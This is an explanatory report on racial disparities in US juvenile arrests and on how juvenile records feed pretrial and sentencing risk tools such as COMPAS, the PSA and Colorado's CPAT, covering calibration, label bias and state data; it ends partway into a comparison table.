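# Racial disparities in US juvenile arrests and the use of juvenile records in criminal justice risk tools

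## Juvenile arrests, juvenile records and risk scores

US courts and probation departments use risk tools to help decide whom to release before trial, how to sentence people and how closely to supervise them. A risk tool is a checklist or statistical model that uses facts about a person to score their chance of being arrested again or missing a court date. Nearly every state and the federal system have adopted one in some form, according to *Risk Assessment*, a guide from the criminal justice news outlet The Appeal.

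Some of the facts used in a risk score can date from childhood. If police arrest a 20-year-old for shoplifting, an arrest at 14 may add points to the score the judge sees when setting bail. Raphael and Rozo (2016), in *Racial Disparities in the Acquisition of Juvenile Arrest Records*, list age at first arrest among the common inputs to such scores. In 2019 police arrested Black youths at about 2.4 times the rate of white youths, according to national figures in Puzzanchera, Hockenberry and Sickmund's *Youth and the Juvenile Justice System* (2022). Black adults are therefore more likely than white adults to receive any points that a score adds for a juvenile arrest.

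People who study and run risk tools disagree about how to treat past juvenile arrests. Some would leave juvenile records out of the scores, while others would keep them as one factor among several. Still others would change what the tools predict or limit what a court may do based on a score.

### From police contact to disposition

States and counties differ in how they handle young suspects, so any general account is a simplification. Suppose the 20-year-old's earlier arrest happened when he was 14, after he walked out of a store with a pair of headphones and a guard called the police.

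The officer who answers such a call usually talks to the store's staff, the boy and his parents, and looks up any earlier contacts. The officer may then arrest the boy or steer him into a program without an arrest, which Puzzanchera and colleagues call pre-arrest diversion. Definitions of arrest vary. Under the broadest one that Raphael and Rozo give, an arrest happens once a suspect is no longer free to leave. Under a narrower one, the officer must detain the suspect with the intention of seeking charges and record the detention.

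After an arrest the officer can still let the boy go with a warning, often a call to his parents, and the department logs the matter as handled internally. A citation is more serious and requires the officer to write out a notice to appear in court. Booking is more serious still and can last several hours at a local detention facility. Staff there record his name and address, search him, photograph him and take his fingerprints. The prints link this arrest to any later one, and they go with the arrest report to the state's criminal history repository and to the FBI.

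Whether police warn, cite or book a boy greatly affects his future record. A warning, or a citation that never leads to a conviction, often leaves no trace in the state's file. A booked arrest stays there even if nobody brings a case against him. Raphael and Rozo found that in California in 2012, police booked fewer than 40 percent of arrested juveniles at most ages, cited slightly over 40 percent and handled about a fifth in some other way. Among people arrested at 18 or older, police booked between 70 and 80 percent. The evidence that citations tend to drop out of the record is weaker. It rests partly on conversations with officials, including state analysts who often receive court outcomes with no matching arrest, which they call "orphaned" dispositions.

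The police then decide whether to pass the case on. In 2019, according to Puzzanchera and colleagues, US police departments handled just over a quarter of juvenile arrests themselves and released the youth, referred about six in ten to juvenile court, and sent the rest to criminal prosecution or other agencies. A referral is a complaint to the court's intake office, which the probation department or the prosecutor usually runs. Schools, relatives and probation officers can also make referrals, but police made 84 percent of them in 2023, according to *Juvenile Court Statistics 2023* (Hockenberry and Puzzanchera, 2025).

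Intake staff check whether the evidence would support the allegation and dismiss the case if it would not. Otherwise, they can divert the boy, meaning that they settle the matter informally, or take him to court. Informal settlements also create records. The federal Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention (OJJDP) explains in its *Case Flow Diagram* that the terms often go into a written agreement, generally called a consent decree, which may require him to repay the store, attend school or keep a curfew. In most jurisdictions he must first admit the act. If he keeps to the terms, the case is dismissed with no finding against him, but his admission is on file somewhere.

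To send the case to court, intake files a petition, which sets out the allegations and asks the judge to declare the boy delinquent. A different petition asks the judge to move the case to adult criminal court. Judges did so in about 1 percent of petitioned cases in 2023, though in many states prosecutors or statutes can send a youth there without a judge's approval. The court may hold the boy in a locked facility while the case is pending, as courts did in 24 percent of cases in 2023.

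At the adjudicatory hearing, witnesses testify and a judge, or in some states a jury, decides whether the juvenile committed the offense. A finding that he did is called an adjudication, the juvenile counterpart of a conviction. Probation staff then investigate his background and write a report with recommendations, sometimes attaching a psychological evaluation. After reading the report, the judge orders a disposition, the counterpart of a sentence. The disposition is usually probation, sometimes placement in a residential facility, and sometimes only restitution or community service.

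By then the police, the state repository, the probation department and the court may each hold part of the record. Sealing rules vary by state and determine who can see those parts later.

### What an arrest establishes

Most cases never get as far as an adjudication. Hockenberry and Puzzanchera estimate that juvenile courts handled 653,800 delinquency cases in 2023, where a case is one youth on one new referral, whether the referral lists one burglary or four. Scaled down to 1,000 typical cases, their figures give these endings:

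| How the case ended | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No petition, dismissed | 189 |
| No petition, informal probation or other sanction | 287 |
| Petition, moved to adult court | 6 |
| Petition, no adjudication, dismissed | 144 |
| Petition, no adjudication, informal probation or other sanction | 135 |
| Petition, adjudicated | 240 |

(The rows add to slightly more than 1,000 because of rounding.)

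About a quarter of cases referred to juvenile court end in an adjudication, a finding that the youth committed the offense. Only six in ten juvenile arrests reach juvenile court, which suggests that roughly one in seven leads to an adjudication. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two different years and because some referrals do not begin with an arrest.

An arrest records that an officer thought there was reason enough to detain someone, not that the person was guilty. But the lack of an adjudication doesn't show that a youth was innocent. In 422 of the 1,000 cases, the youth received some sanction without being adjudicated, and many of these youths will have had to admit the act to get those terms. The National Academies' *Current Practice in the Juvenile Justice System* concludes that nobody can infer how dangerous a youth's behavior was solely from how the system handled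 him, because bureaucracy, money and politics also affect the handling.

Arrest counts are also a poor measure of crime. Victims never report many of the offenses that young people commit, and police never arrest many of the youths responsible. Police can make one arrest after several burglaries, or arrest four people for the same burglary. Multiple arrests for one crime are fairly common among juveniles because they offend in groups more often than adults do. Some arrests are for conduct that is illegal only for minors. Of the 696,620 juvenile arrests in 2019, 14,650 were for curfew and loitering violations.

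Juvenile drug arrests can fall sharply while reported drug use stays nearly level. Between 2008 and 2019, the share of high school seniors who told a national survey that they had used an illicit drug in the past year stayed between 36 and 40 percent. Over the same years, the drug arrest rate for 17-year-olds fell by 55 percent, from 1,655 to 745 per 100,000. Surveys are imperfect because people forget and some won't admit to crimes. Still, the drop in arrests looks more like a change in enforcement than a change in teenagers' behavior, and Puzzanchera and colleagues interpret it in much the same way.

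### How a risk tool is built

Most risk tools use simple arithmetic rather than the neural networks behind modern chatbots. The developer starts with past cases. For example, a county might have files on 10,000 people it released some years ago. For each person, the developer enters facts known at the time of release, called items, and what happened next, typically whether police arrested the person again within two years. The developer then builds the tool to predict that recorded event, called the outcome label.

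Next the developer works out how much each item adds to the prediction when the other items stay the same, and converts the answers into weights. Suppose police rearrested 10 percent of the people who had none of the traits below. Being under 23 added 20 percentage points to that rate, an adult conviction added another 20, and an arrest before age 18 added 10. At one point for every 10 percentage points, this invented tool has three items:

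| Item | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| Under 23 at the current arrest | 2 |
| At least one adult conviction | 2 |
| Any arrest before age 18 | 1 |

Scores run from 0 to 5. The predicted chance of rearrest is 10 percent at a score of 0 and rises by 10 percentage points with each additional point. The last step is to set a cut-off, and in this example the county calls anyone with 3 or more points "high risk".

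A 20-year-old with no adult convictions gets 2 points for his age and 1 for a juvenile arrest. His total of 3 corresponds to a predicted risk of 40 percent, and the judge's sheet labels him "high risk". Another 20-year-old on the same charge with no juvenile arrest gets 2 points, a predicted risk of 30 percent and no label. The juvenile arrest raised the first man's predicted risk by ten percentage points, which put him above a cutoff that the county chose rather than derived from the data.

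"High risk" here means a 40 percent chance, so police will probably not arrest him again. Real tools have the same feature. In its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, civil society groups and research labs, cites a study of a pretrial tool with five risk levels. Only 35 percent of defendants at the highest level missed court or were arrested again before trial, though a reader might well have guessed 80 percent or more. The Partnership also points out that a tool can predict well in one jurisdiction and badly in another, so each jurisdiction needs its own check.

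### Calibration, false positives and label bias

There is more than one way to check whether a tool treats two groups alike, and the checks can disagree. Suppose the county scores 1,000 people in each of two groups and follows them for two years:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 250 | 100 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 250 | 100 |
| Not high risk, rearrested | 100 | 160 |
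| Not high risk, not rearrested | 400 | 640 |

A tool is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. This tool is calibrated, at least for its two categories. In each group, half of the high-risk people and a fifth of the others had a new arrest, so a judge can read "high risk" the same way for everybody.

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not go on to have the outcome but whom the tool had flagged as high-risk. It is 38 percent in group A (250 of 650) and 14 percent in group B (100 of 740). Among people who do not have the outcome, those in group A are therefore nearly three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

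Group A's false positive rate is higher because police rearrested 35 percent of group A and 26 percent of group B, and more of group A scored above the cut-off. The county could lower group A's rate by requiring a higher score before flagging its members, but then "high risk" would indicate a different likelihood of rearrest for each group. The Partnership on AI concludes that it is generally impossible to satisfy both standards at once with criminal justice data. In a well-known 2016 dispute, the news organization ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a commercial tool, had unequal error rates for Black and white defendants in a Florida county. The company behind COMPAS answered that Black and white defendants with high scores were about equally likely to be rearrested.

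Both measures rely on recorded rearrests, so neither will reveal whether those records are skewed. Label bias occurs when the outcome label differs systematically from what it stands for, in this case when new arrests are a skewed measure of new crimes. For example, two neighborhoods might each have 1,000 people on release, 300 of whom commit a new theft. Police patrol the first neighborhood heavily and arrest 150 of the thieves, while in the second they arrest 75. A tool that fits these data perfectly will rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as risky, even though the same share of people in each committed a theft. The tool will also pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same arrests.

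The size of the error depends on the crime. Victims report nearly all bank robberies, so the label probably misses few of them. Marijuana possession is at the other extreme. The Partnership notes that Black and white Americans use the drug at similar rates, but police are much more likely to arrest Black users.

A juvenile item adds a further complication because, as The Appeal points out, arrests are then both a predictor and the outcome being predicted. If heavy patrols in the 20-year-old's neighborhood helped produce both his arrest at 14 and his next one at 21, the item's point on the checklist would partly reflect where the police were.

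## How large the racial gap in juvenile arrests is

In 2024, US police made 3,697 arrests for every 100,000 Black juveniles and 1,214 for every 100,000 white juveniles, a ratio of about three to one. The rate for American Indian and Alaska Native juveniles was 1,793, about one and a half times the white rate. For Asian juveniles it was 362, less than a third of the white rate. These figures come from the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025), a think tank brief with reconstructed national arrest rates going back to 1980.

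Each rate covers one year, while a juvenile record builds up over several. If the 2024 rates held for all eight years between a child's tenth and eighteenth birthdays, police would make about 30 arrests for every 100 Black youths and about 10 for every 100 white youths. Fewer than 30 in 100 Black youths would have a record, because police arrest some of them more than once. The national figures count arrests, not people, so they don't show how many youths in each group have ever been arrested.

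### The trend since 1980

Juvenile arrests rose until the mid-1990s and have fallen steeply since. The rate for all youths in 2024 was 83 percent below its 1996 peak, as Hurst (2026), who directs the National Center for Juvenile Justice, reported in *What Story Does the Data Tell?* The racial gap has changed as follows:

| Year | Black arrests per 100,000 | White arrests per 100,000 | Ratio | Difference |
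|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 9,910 | 6,070 | 1.6 | 3,840 |
| Peak (Black 1995, white 1996) | 15,355 | 7,649 | 2.0 | 7,706 |
| 2019 | 4,350 | 1,760 | 2.5 | 2,590 |
| 2020 | 2,500 | 1,090 | 2.3 | 1,410 |
| 2024 | 3,697 | 1,214 | 3.0 | 2,483 |

(The Council on Criminal Justice gives exact rates for the peaks and for 2024. The other rates follow from the percentage changes it reports, to the nearest ten.)

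The ratio grew because the white rate fell by a larger percentage. By 2024 the Black rate was down to 24 percent of its peak and the white rate to 16 percent, so the ratio was 1.5 times its mid-1990s level (24/16). But the difference between the two rates, shown in the last column of the table, shrank by two-thirds, and a Black youth today is far less likely to acquire an arrest record than one was in 1995.

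Risk tools that add points for a juvenile arrest now add them for fewer young adults, but a larger share of those young adults are Black. Black juveniles accounted for roughly 28 percent of juvenile arrests in the mid-1990s and 38 percent in 2024. Older defendants grew up when police arrested juveniles of every race several times as often as they do now. Someone who was 15 in 1995, for example, is about 46 today.

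Much of the recent rise in the ratio of Black to white juvenile arrest rates came after the pandemic. Between 2020 and 2024, the Black rate rose by 48 percent and the white rate by 11 percent. The year 2019 is a better baseline than 2020, when schools were closed and police made fewer stops. The ratio still rose between 2019 and 2024, because the white rate fell by 31 percent and the Black rate by only 15 percent. The ratio of American Indian to white arrest rates has also risen, from 1.1 in 1996 to 1.5 in 2024.

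### How far to trust the national figures

The federal government stopped publishing arrest rates by race after 2020, so the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, reconstructed them. The FBI still estimates total arrests nationwide, adjusting for agencies that do not report. It also publishes tables by age, sex and race, but these cover only the agencies that did report. According to the Council's *Methodology and Data Sources* (2025), its researchers multiplied the national estimate by each group's share of reported arrests. In 2005, for example, boys accounted for 12.8 percent of reported violent-crime arrests. The FBI estimated 603,503 violent-crime arrests nationwide that year, so the researchers assigned about 77,200 of them to boys. They used the same method to divide arrests by race within each offense category.

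The rebuilt series agrees well with the federal one where they overlap. *Youth Justice by the Numbers*, a brief from the advocacy group The Sentencing Project, gives the last federal rates, for 2020, as 2,487 for Black youths and 1,080 for white youths. The Black-to-white ratio is 2.3, the same as in the rebuilt series. For 2019, the rebuilt ratio is about 2.5 and the federal one about 2.4.

The series has no figures for 2016 or 2021. In 2021 the FBI moved to a new reporting system, and several large police departments sent no data. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) states that the 2021 crime estimates fall below the standard for national representativeness. It is therefore unclear exactly when the ratio began to rise between 2020 and 2022.

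Two technical problems could have exaggerated the rise, though neither seems to account for much of it. First, the researchers had to switch population sources after 2020, and an undercount of Black youths would inflate their arrest rate. But the arrest counts, which don't depend on population figures, show a similar change. Between 2020 and 2024, arrests rose by 41 percent for Black juveniles and 8 percent for white juveniles. If neither population had changed, those increases would have raised the ratio from 2.3 to about 3.0.

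Second, some arrest reports leave out the youth's race. This affects fewer than 20,000 juvenile arrests a year, though the number jumped in 2022. The researchers in effect divided these arrests among racial groups in the same proportions as the arrests with a recorded race. If 20,000 arrests in 2024 lacked a race and all were of white youths, the ratio would still be about 2.8.

A more serious weakness is that the series does not count Hispanic youths separately. The FBI records ethnicity apart from race, so most Hispanic youths are counted as white. If police arrest them more often than other white youths, the white rate is too high and the Black-to-white ratio is too low. The problem looks small in juvenile court records, which do count Hispanic youths separately. In 2023, according to Hockenberry and Puzzanchera, courts handled 15.1 delinquency cases per 1,000 Hispanic youths, 15.4 per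 1,000 white youths and 47.4 per 1,000 Black youths. The Black rate was 3.1 times the white rate, and adding Hispanic youths to the white group would barely change that ratio.

Court records, which are kept separately from police records, also show the gap widening. Since 2005 the case rate has fallen by 62 percent for white youths and 56 percent for Black youths, which implies that the ratio of Black to white rates was about 2.7 in 2005. These figures are also estimates, based on a nonrandom sample of courts covering 80 percent of the juvenile population.

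The latest national arrest rates by race are for 2024. The FBI released its 2025 summary in August 2026. Among agencies that reported in both 2024 and 2025, juvenile arrests fell by 5.0 percent for violent crime and 12.2 percent for property crime, but the summary doesn't break these figures down by race. The raw 2024 arrest files by age, sex and race did not come out until July 2026, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *July 2026 Month in Review* (2026).

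### California and Massachusetts

In California, the Black juvenile arrest rate was more than five times the white rate in 2024, up from three times in 2010, according to *The Continued Criminalization of Black Youth* (Mendiola Ross, 2026). These rates count arrests per 100,000 residents under 18, so California's 2024 Black rate of 1,527 looks low next to national rates, which use youths aged 10 to 17. Including babies and small children, whom police almost never arrest, lowers both groups' rates but changes the ratio between them much less.

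The California Office of Youth and Community Restoration's *Understanding California's Youth Arrest Trends* (2025) uses residents aged 14 to 17 instead, and the result is similar. The ratio rose from about 2.5 in 2000 to 5.7 in 2024, while the number of youth arrests fell by 84 percent.

California's Black-white ratio is higher than the national ratio of three partly because the state counts Hispanic youths separately from white youths. Hispanic youths make up 52 percent of California residents under 18, and police there arrest them at about one and a half times the white rate. If California put the two groups together, as the national series mostly does, its Black-white ratio would drop from more than five to about four, still well above the national figure.

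Police in California made 30,568 juvenile arrests in 2025, 7 percent fewer than in 2024, according to the California Department of Justice's *Juvenile Justice in California 2025* (2026). Black youths accounted for 21.7 percent of the arrests, though they are about 5 percent of the state's minors. White youths accounted for 17.7 percent of the arrests.

The racial gap varies widely by offense, which the overall figure doesn't show. Black youths made up 39 percent of juvenile robbery arrests in California in 2025, but only 6 percent of misdemeanor drug and alcohol arrests, which is close to their share of the population. Felonies accounted for 54 percent of the arrests of Black youths and 40 percent of the arrests of white youths.

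Massachusetts police can usually choose whether to bring a youth to court by arresting him or by issuing a summons, which tells him to appear on a set date. The law requires an arrest for a few offenses, such as violating a protective order. Otherwise, police are trained to prefer a summons and to save arrest for youths who threaten public safety or seem unlikely to appear in court. In the year to June 2025, police arrested Black youths aged 12 to 17 at 4.2 times the white rate and summonsed them at 2.8 times the white rate, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Child Advocate, a state oversight agency.

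Cases against Black youths were more likely to begin with an arrest, partly because the charges were more serious. About 60 percent of cases against Black youths began with an arrest, compared with about half of those against white youths. The gap was much smaller among misdemeanors, at 34 percent for Black youths and 30 percent for white youths. Among felonies, it was 88 percent and 79 percent. Both categories are broad, so the charges within each may still differ between the two groups.

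The difference is wider among the youngest. At ages 12 and 13, police made an arrest in 54 percent of cases against Black youths and 42 percent of those against white youths. The two groups had 277 and 421 cases, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An arrest at 12 could matter for a long time, because some risk tools add points for a low age at first arrest. A child who got a summons for the same act might have no arrest to count.

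### From arrest to court, diversion and detention

An arrest in Massachusetts also makes a court case more likely. When police use a summons instead, a court official, the clerk magistrate, reviews the case and can dismiss it or divert the youth to a program. Cases that begin with an arrest usually skip this review. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Child Advocate, police and others brought about 3.6 times as many initial cases per person against Black youths as against white youths. A formal filing followed in 75% of the cases against Black youths and 64% of those against white youths, so the ratio for formal filings was about 4.3. The arraignment, a later step, creates the youth's official criminal record in the state.

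National figures follow the same pattern. The Sentencing Project reports that in 2022, courts kept 52 of every 100 cases involving white youths out of formal processing, but only 41 of every 100 involving Black youths. (The group calls this diversion, although the figures appear to include cases that intake staff simply dismissed.) Courts detained youths in 29 of every 100 Black cases and 19 of every 100 white ones. In 2021 they committed youths to a facility in 8.7 of every 100 Black cases and 5.3 of every 100 white cases. Applying these shares to the 2023 court referral rates gives a rough picture of how the gap accumulates:

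| Stage | Cases per 1,000 Black youths | Cases per 1,000 white youths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to juvenile court | 47.4 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| Formal petition | 28.0 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Detention while the case is pending | 13.7 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Commitment to a facility | 4.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 |

Most of the gap already exists when cases reach court, and later decisions widen it. In a one-day count in 2023, 293 per 100,000 Black youths were in custody, compared with 52 per 100,000 white youths, a ratio of 5.6. The gap is much larger for pretrial detention in Massachusetts, where Black youths are 10 percent of the population aged 12 to 17 but 38 percent of admissions, while white youths are 62 percent of the population and 17 percent of admissions. The admission rate for Black youths is therefore about 14 times the rate for white youths.

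In every year from 2005 to 2022, delinquency cases involving white youths were the least likely to lead to detention. They were also the most likely to end in diversion in every year except 2022 (Puzzanchera, 2024, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Processing of Delinquency Cases, 2005–2022*).

But not every decision goes against Black youths. In 2025, California police referred 45 percent of the Black juveniles they arrested to probation, compared with 53 percent of the white juveniles. Probation departments and prosecutors then filed petitions in 61 percent of the cases they received involving Black juveniles and 47 percent of those involving white juveniles. In Massachusetts, courts dismissed Black youths' cases more often than white youths' cases. The Massachusetts Office of the Child Advocate worries that many of those Black youths should never have been in court. That is a reasonable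 reading, but courts would also dismiss more of their cases if the evidence against them were weaker.

These later gaps compare all cases, regardless of the charge or the youth's history. Nationally, the broad mix of charges was similar for Black and white youths in 2023, with offenses against people making up 39 percent of Black youths' cases and 38 percent of white youths' cases. But that category ranges from simple assault to homicide. White youths accounted for 40 percent of simple assault cases and 13 percent of robbery cases, and courts are more likely to detain a youth for robbery. Earlier arrests can also influence the detention decision, so a gap at one stage can contribute to a gap at the next.

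Following the same youths from arrest to disposition would be better, but the published figures rarely allow it. California police reported sending 14,317 arrests to probation in 2025, while probation departments recorded 39,068 referrals from law enforcement. The California Department of Justice attributes the mismatch partly to different definitions and tells readers not to compare the two figures. Nationally, court cases also outnumber juvenile arrests. The ratios at each stage are informative, but dividing court cases by arrests would not give the chance that an arrest leads to court.

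### What the ratio says about causes

A three-to-one ratio could have many explanations. Black and white youths might commit different numbers of offenses, or police might respond differently to the same conduct. Victims may report some offenses more readily than others, and towns with good diversion programs will make fewer arrests. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) reports racial differences in victimization and serious offending as well as in police stops and arrests. Arrest rates alone can't show how much each cause contributes to the gap, so estimating this requires other evidence on conduct, such as surveys and victims' reports.

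A rising ratio doesn't prove that police have become less even-handed, either. Suppose police make 500 arrests for serious offenses per 100,000 Black youths and 100 per 100,000 white youths, and 2,000 and 1,000 for minor offenses. The totals are 2,500 and 1,100, a ratio of 2.3. If a new policy cuts minor arrests by 80 percent for both groups, the totals fall to 900 and 300, and the ratio rises to 3.0. The ratio is still 5 for serious offenses and 2 for minor ones. The overall ratio rises only because minor offenses, which have the lower ratio, now make up a smaller share of arrests.

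Something like this may have happened in California. Youth misdemeanor arrests there fell by 84 percent between 2000 and 2019, and felony arrests fell by 75 percent. In 2025, Black youths made up a larger share of felony arrests than of misdemeanor arrests. This explanation is less convincing for the national rise in the gap since 2020, because arrests increased over that period, and far more for Black juveniles than for white ones.

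## How juvenile and sealed records reach bail and sentencing tools

A juvenile arrest can raise an adult's risk score only if the tool has an item that counts it, and tools differ on this. For a 20-year-old whose only earlier arrest was at 14, over a pair of headphones, that arrest would have added 15 points on Colorado's 2013 pretrial tool, which had a maximum score of 82. It would have added no points on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that courts in several states have adopted.

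### A tool that excludes juvenile history

The PSA comes from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy. It rates the chance of a missed court date and the chance of a new arrest on separate scales from 1 to 6, according to the *PSA Scoring App*, and it can add a flag for violence. Staff fill it in using only records.

Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) allows staff to use only a person's adult criminal history and adult court appearances. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) had already based every factor on adult history. Staff still apply some of the finer points differently from place to place. APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual 2022 Edition* (2022), from the project that supports the tool's users, lets places that had already validated the PSA keep the 2020 scoring rules.

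The exclusion covers only juvenile court history, so an adult conviction for something a person did before turning 18 can still count. Some states used to send 17-year-olds to adult court but no longer do. Under the Arizona manual, staff are to count adult convictions from that time, even though a juvenile court would hear the same cases today. Two people with the same conduct at the same age can therefore score differently depending on where or when they were charged.

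Age is also a factor in itself. Staff record whether the defendant was 20 or younger, 21 or 22, or at least 23 at the current arrest, and a separate factor applies to people 20 or younger who face a violent charge. The 20-year-old is in the youngest group regardless of what happened when he was 14.

### Counts of arrests and adjudications

By contrast, COMPAS, the commercial tool at the center of the 2016 dispute over error rates, counts juvenile arrests. *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), a guide from its maker, Northpointe, lists the questions behind each scale. One asks how many times the person has been arrested before "as an adult or juvenile," counting only criminal arrests. The wording doesn't require an adjudication, and an arrest at 14 adds as much to the total as one at 30.

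That question counts toward two of the tool's main risk scales. It is an item on the scale for missed court dates, and it is part of the Criminal Involvement scale, which is itself part of the General Recidivism Risk scale. A third scale, for violent recidivism, uses a history of juvenile violence among other factors. The guide gives no weights, so a defendant who reads it can learn that his juvenile arrest counts, but not how much.

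Agencies can choose which COMPAS scales to use. A pretrial office might run only the scale for missed court dates, while a probation department runs the recidivism scales. Michigan has used COMPAS in presentence investigations, which produce the background reports that judges read before sentencing. The *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) covers that use. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) still describes COMPAS as widely used.

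Most outside research on COMPAS relies on a file that ProPublica compiled on defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had already scored. The file has separate columns for juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanors and other juvenile offenses. Researchers can use these columns to study how scores vary with juvenile history, but the columns don't record the data the company used to build the tool or the answers staff entered. The file is therefore not the COMPAS training dataset, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call it that.

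Other instruments count only findings of guilt. STRONG-R, a tool from Washington State, has an item for prior juvenile felony convictions that runs from none to five or more, according to Washington State University's *Appendix I STRONG R Item Scoring* (2015). Another item covers age at first conviction, with a separate bracket for people under 15. Both items appear in only some of the tool's eight scoring models.

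Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines are stricter about which juvenile adjudications count. They use a Prior Record Score, which follows rules about past offenses and, unlike a risk tool, doesn't estimate the chance of a new arrest. Under the seventh edition (204 Pa. Code § 303.6), a juvenile adjudication counts only if the offense took place on or after the person's 14th birthday and the juvenile court expressly found that the adjudication was for a felony or for another offense on a short list. If one disposition covered several adjudications, only the most serious counts.

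These conditions exclude most juvenile arrests from the score, because only about one in seven leads to an adjudication and many adjudications are for misdemeanors. A misdemeanor shoplifting case at 14 would not add to the score unless the offense was on the list.

The eighth edition of the guidelines still counts juvenile adjudications, but all of them eventually lapse. The seventh edition let only certain adjudications lapse, according to *For the Defense*, a magazine for defense lawyers. The wait now depends on how serious the earlier offense was. Adult convictions in the most serious group lapse after 25 years without a new crime, and those in the next group after 15 years. The prosecution must prove any prior offense it wants counted, but only by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not).

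The federal sentencing guidelines also produce a criminal history score. In the 2024 manual, section 4A1.2(d) sets the points for offenses before age 18:

- A juvenile sentence of at least 60 days in confinement adds 2 points if the person got out within five years before starting the new offense.
- Any other juvenile sentence adds 1 point if the court imposed it within those five years.
- A sentence from an adult court of more than 13 months in prison adds 3 points.

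An arrest alone adds no points to a defendant's federal criminal history score, and neither does diversion from juvenile court. Probation imposed at 16 adds 1 point if the defendant commits a federal offense at 20, but none if he commits it at 22. A defendant with 1 point stays in the lowest of the six criminal history categories, but 2 points move him up to the next one.

### Age at first arrest

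A risk tool can include information from a juvenile record through an item on age at first arrest, even if the item doesn't refer to juvenile court. The record's effect on the score depends on the item's cut-off age and the person's other arrests.

The Ohio pretrial tool sets a high age cut-off for first arrest. The tool dates from 2009, has seven items and requires an interview, according to a federal profile, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool (ORAS-PAT)*. Counties outside Ohio also use it. Ventura County Probation's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2022) tested it in California, where state law requires such testing. On the score sheet in the University of Cincinnati's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pre-Trial Tool (PAT)* (2015), a first arrest before age 32 adds 1 point out of a possible 9. (The accompanying guide also gives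 the point to people first arrested at 32.) Staff count any arrest in which police took the person into custody for a misdemeanor or felony, whatever the outcome of the case. The guide limits missed court dates to adult cases but places no such limit on the first arrest.

The arrest at 14 makes no difference here for the 20-year-old, because he is under 32 and would get the point even if this were his first arrest. The juvenile record matters only for people who had no other arrest before 32. For example, a 40-year-old man who is out of work gets 2 points for that. If his only earlier arrest was at 15, that arrest raises his score to 3 and moves him from the "low" risk group, in which 5 percent missed court or had a new arrest, to the "moderate" group, in which 18 percent did.

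Colorado's first tool, the CPAT, put far more weight on an early arrest. Its item on age at first arrest has these points in the Pretrial Justice Institute's *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT) Administration, Scoring, and Reporting Manual* (2013):

| Age at first arrest | Points |
|---|---|
| This is the first arrest | 0 |
| 35 or older, or unknown | 0 |
| 25 to 34 | 10 |
| 20 to 24 | 12 |
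| 19 or younger | 15 |

Under the manual, an arrest includes being taken into custody, fingerprinted or processed at a juvenile facility. A citation or summons does not count, so the 14-year-old would have had no arrest to report if police had only cited him.

Suppose the 20-year-old rents his home, which adds 4 points, and has no other risk factors. If this is his first arrest, he scores 4 and falls into the lowest of four risk categories. If he was first arrested at 14, he scores 19 and falls into the second lowest. In the data behind the tool, 91 percent of people in the lowest category had no new charges filed against them while on release, compared with 80 percent in the second lowest. For someone who was also arrested at 22, the arrest at 14 would add only 3 points rather than 15, because he would get 12 points for the later arrest anyway.

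The CPAT also counts open or recent juvenile matters. A pending juvenile case adds 13 points, an outstanding juvenile warrant adds 5, current supervision for a juvenile case adds 5, and a past revocation of juvenile supervision adds 4. An 18-year-old with an early arrest, an open juvenile case, current supervision and a past revocation would therefore have 37 points, the top of the second category, before any points for housing or health. However, the manual excludes time in juvenile detention from the items on past jail and prison sentences.

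Researchers at the University of Northern Colorado, who tested the CPAT and designed a replacement, reported that 25 of Colorado's 64 counties used it in October 2017. When they re-estimated the weights on cases from 2015 and 2016, age at first arrest was worth 8 points rather than up to 15. Some courts also had doubts about the tool. In 2021, the chief judge of the Twenty-First Judicial District withdrew its bond guidelines, which relied partly on the CPAT, in *Order Vacating Administrative Order 2018-01 (Bond Guidelines)*.

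The replacement, the CPAT-R, gives 1 point out of 20 for a first arrest at 20 or younger. Someone with only one juvenile arrest is much better off, because this item fell from 18 percent of the maximum score to 5 percent. But the new tool also gives 3 points for two or more prior arrests, and the guide that staff used in the pilot counts juvenile arrests toward the two. Someone with two juvenile arrests can therefore get 4 points, or 20 percent of the maximum, which is slightly more than before.

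A missed juvenile court date adds 3 more points under the pilot guide. A 30-year-old who is out of work and has had no trouble with the police as an adult scores 2, all for unemployment. If police booked him at 14 and again at 16, and he missed one juvenile hearing, he scores 9, which moves him from the first category to the second. In the study, 97 percent of people in the first category avoided a new arrest on release, compared with 82 percent in the second.

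The researchers also checked how often each item flagged people who then had no new arrest and missed no court date. Among these people, the item on age at first arrest flagged 67 percent of Black defendants and 52 percent of white defendants, while the item on prior arrests flagged 37 percent of Black defendants and 46 percent of white defendants. The sample included only 186 Black defendants, so the figures are imprecise, and the age item also covers arrests at 18, 19 and 20. Still, the racial gap in juvenile arrests does not necessarily appear equally in every item that a juvenile arrest can trigger.

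*Section 16-4-106 Pretrial services programs* of the Colorado Revised Statutes requires pretrial programs to make all reasonable efforts to adopt an empirically developed tool and limits the tool's use to assessing pretrial risk. Counties seem to be moving to the newer tool, the CPAT-R. Denver was using it in fiscal year 2024, and Terranova (2024), in *Construction and Implementation of the CPAT-R*, presented the same items and points to officials in Adams County.

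The main instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | What counts from a juvenile past | Points | Is an arrest enough? | Latest evidence of use |
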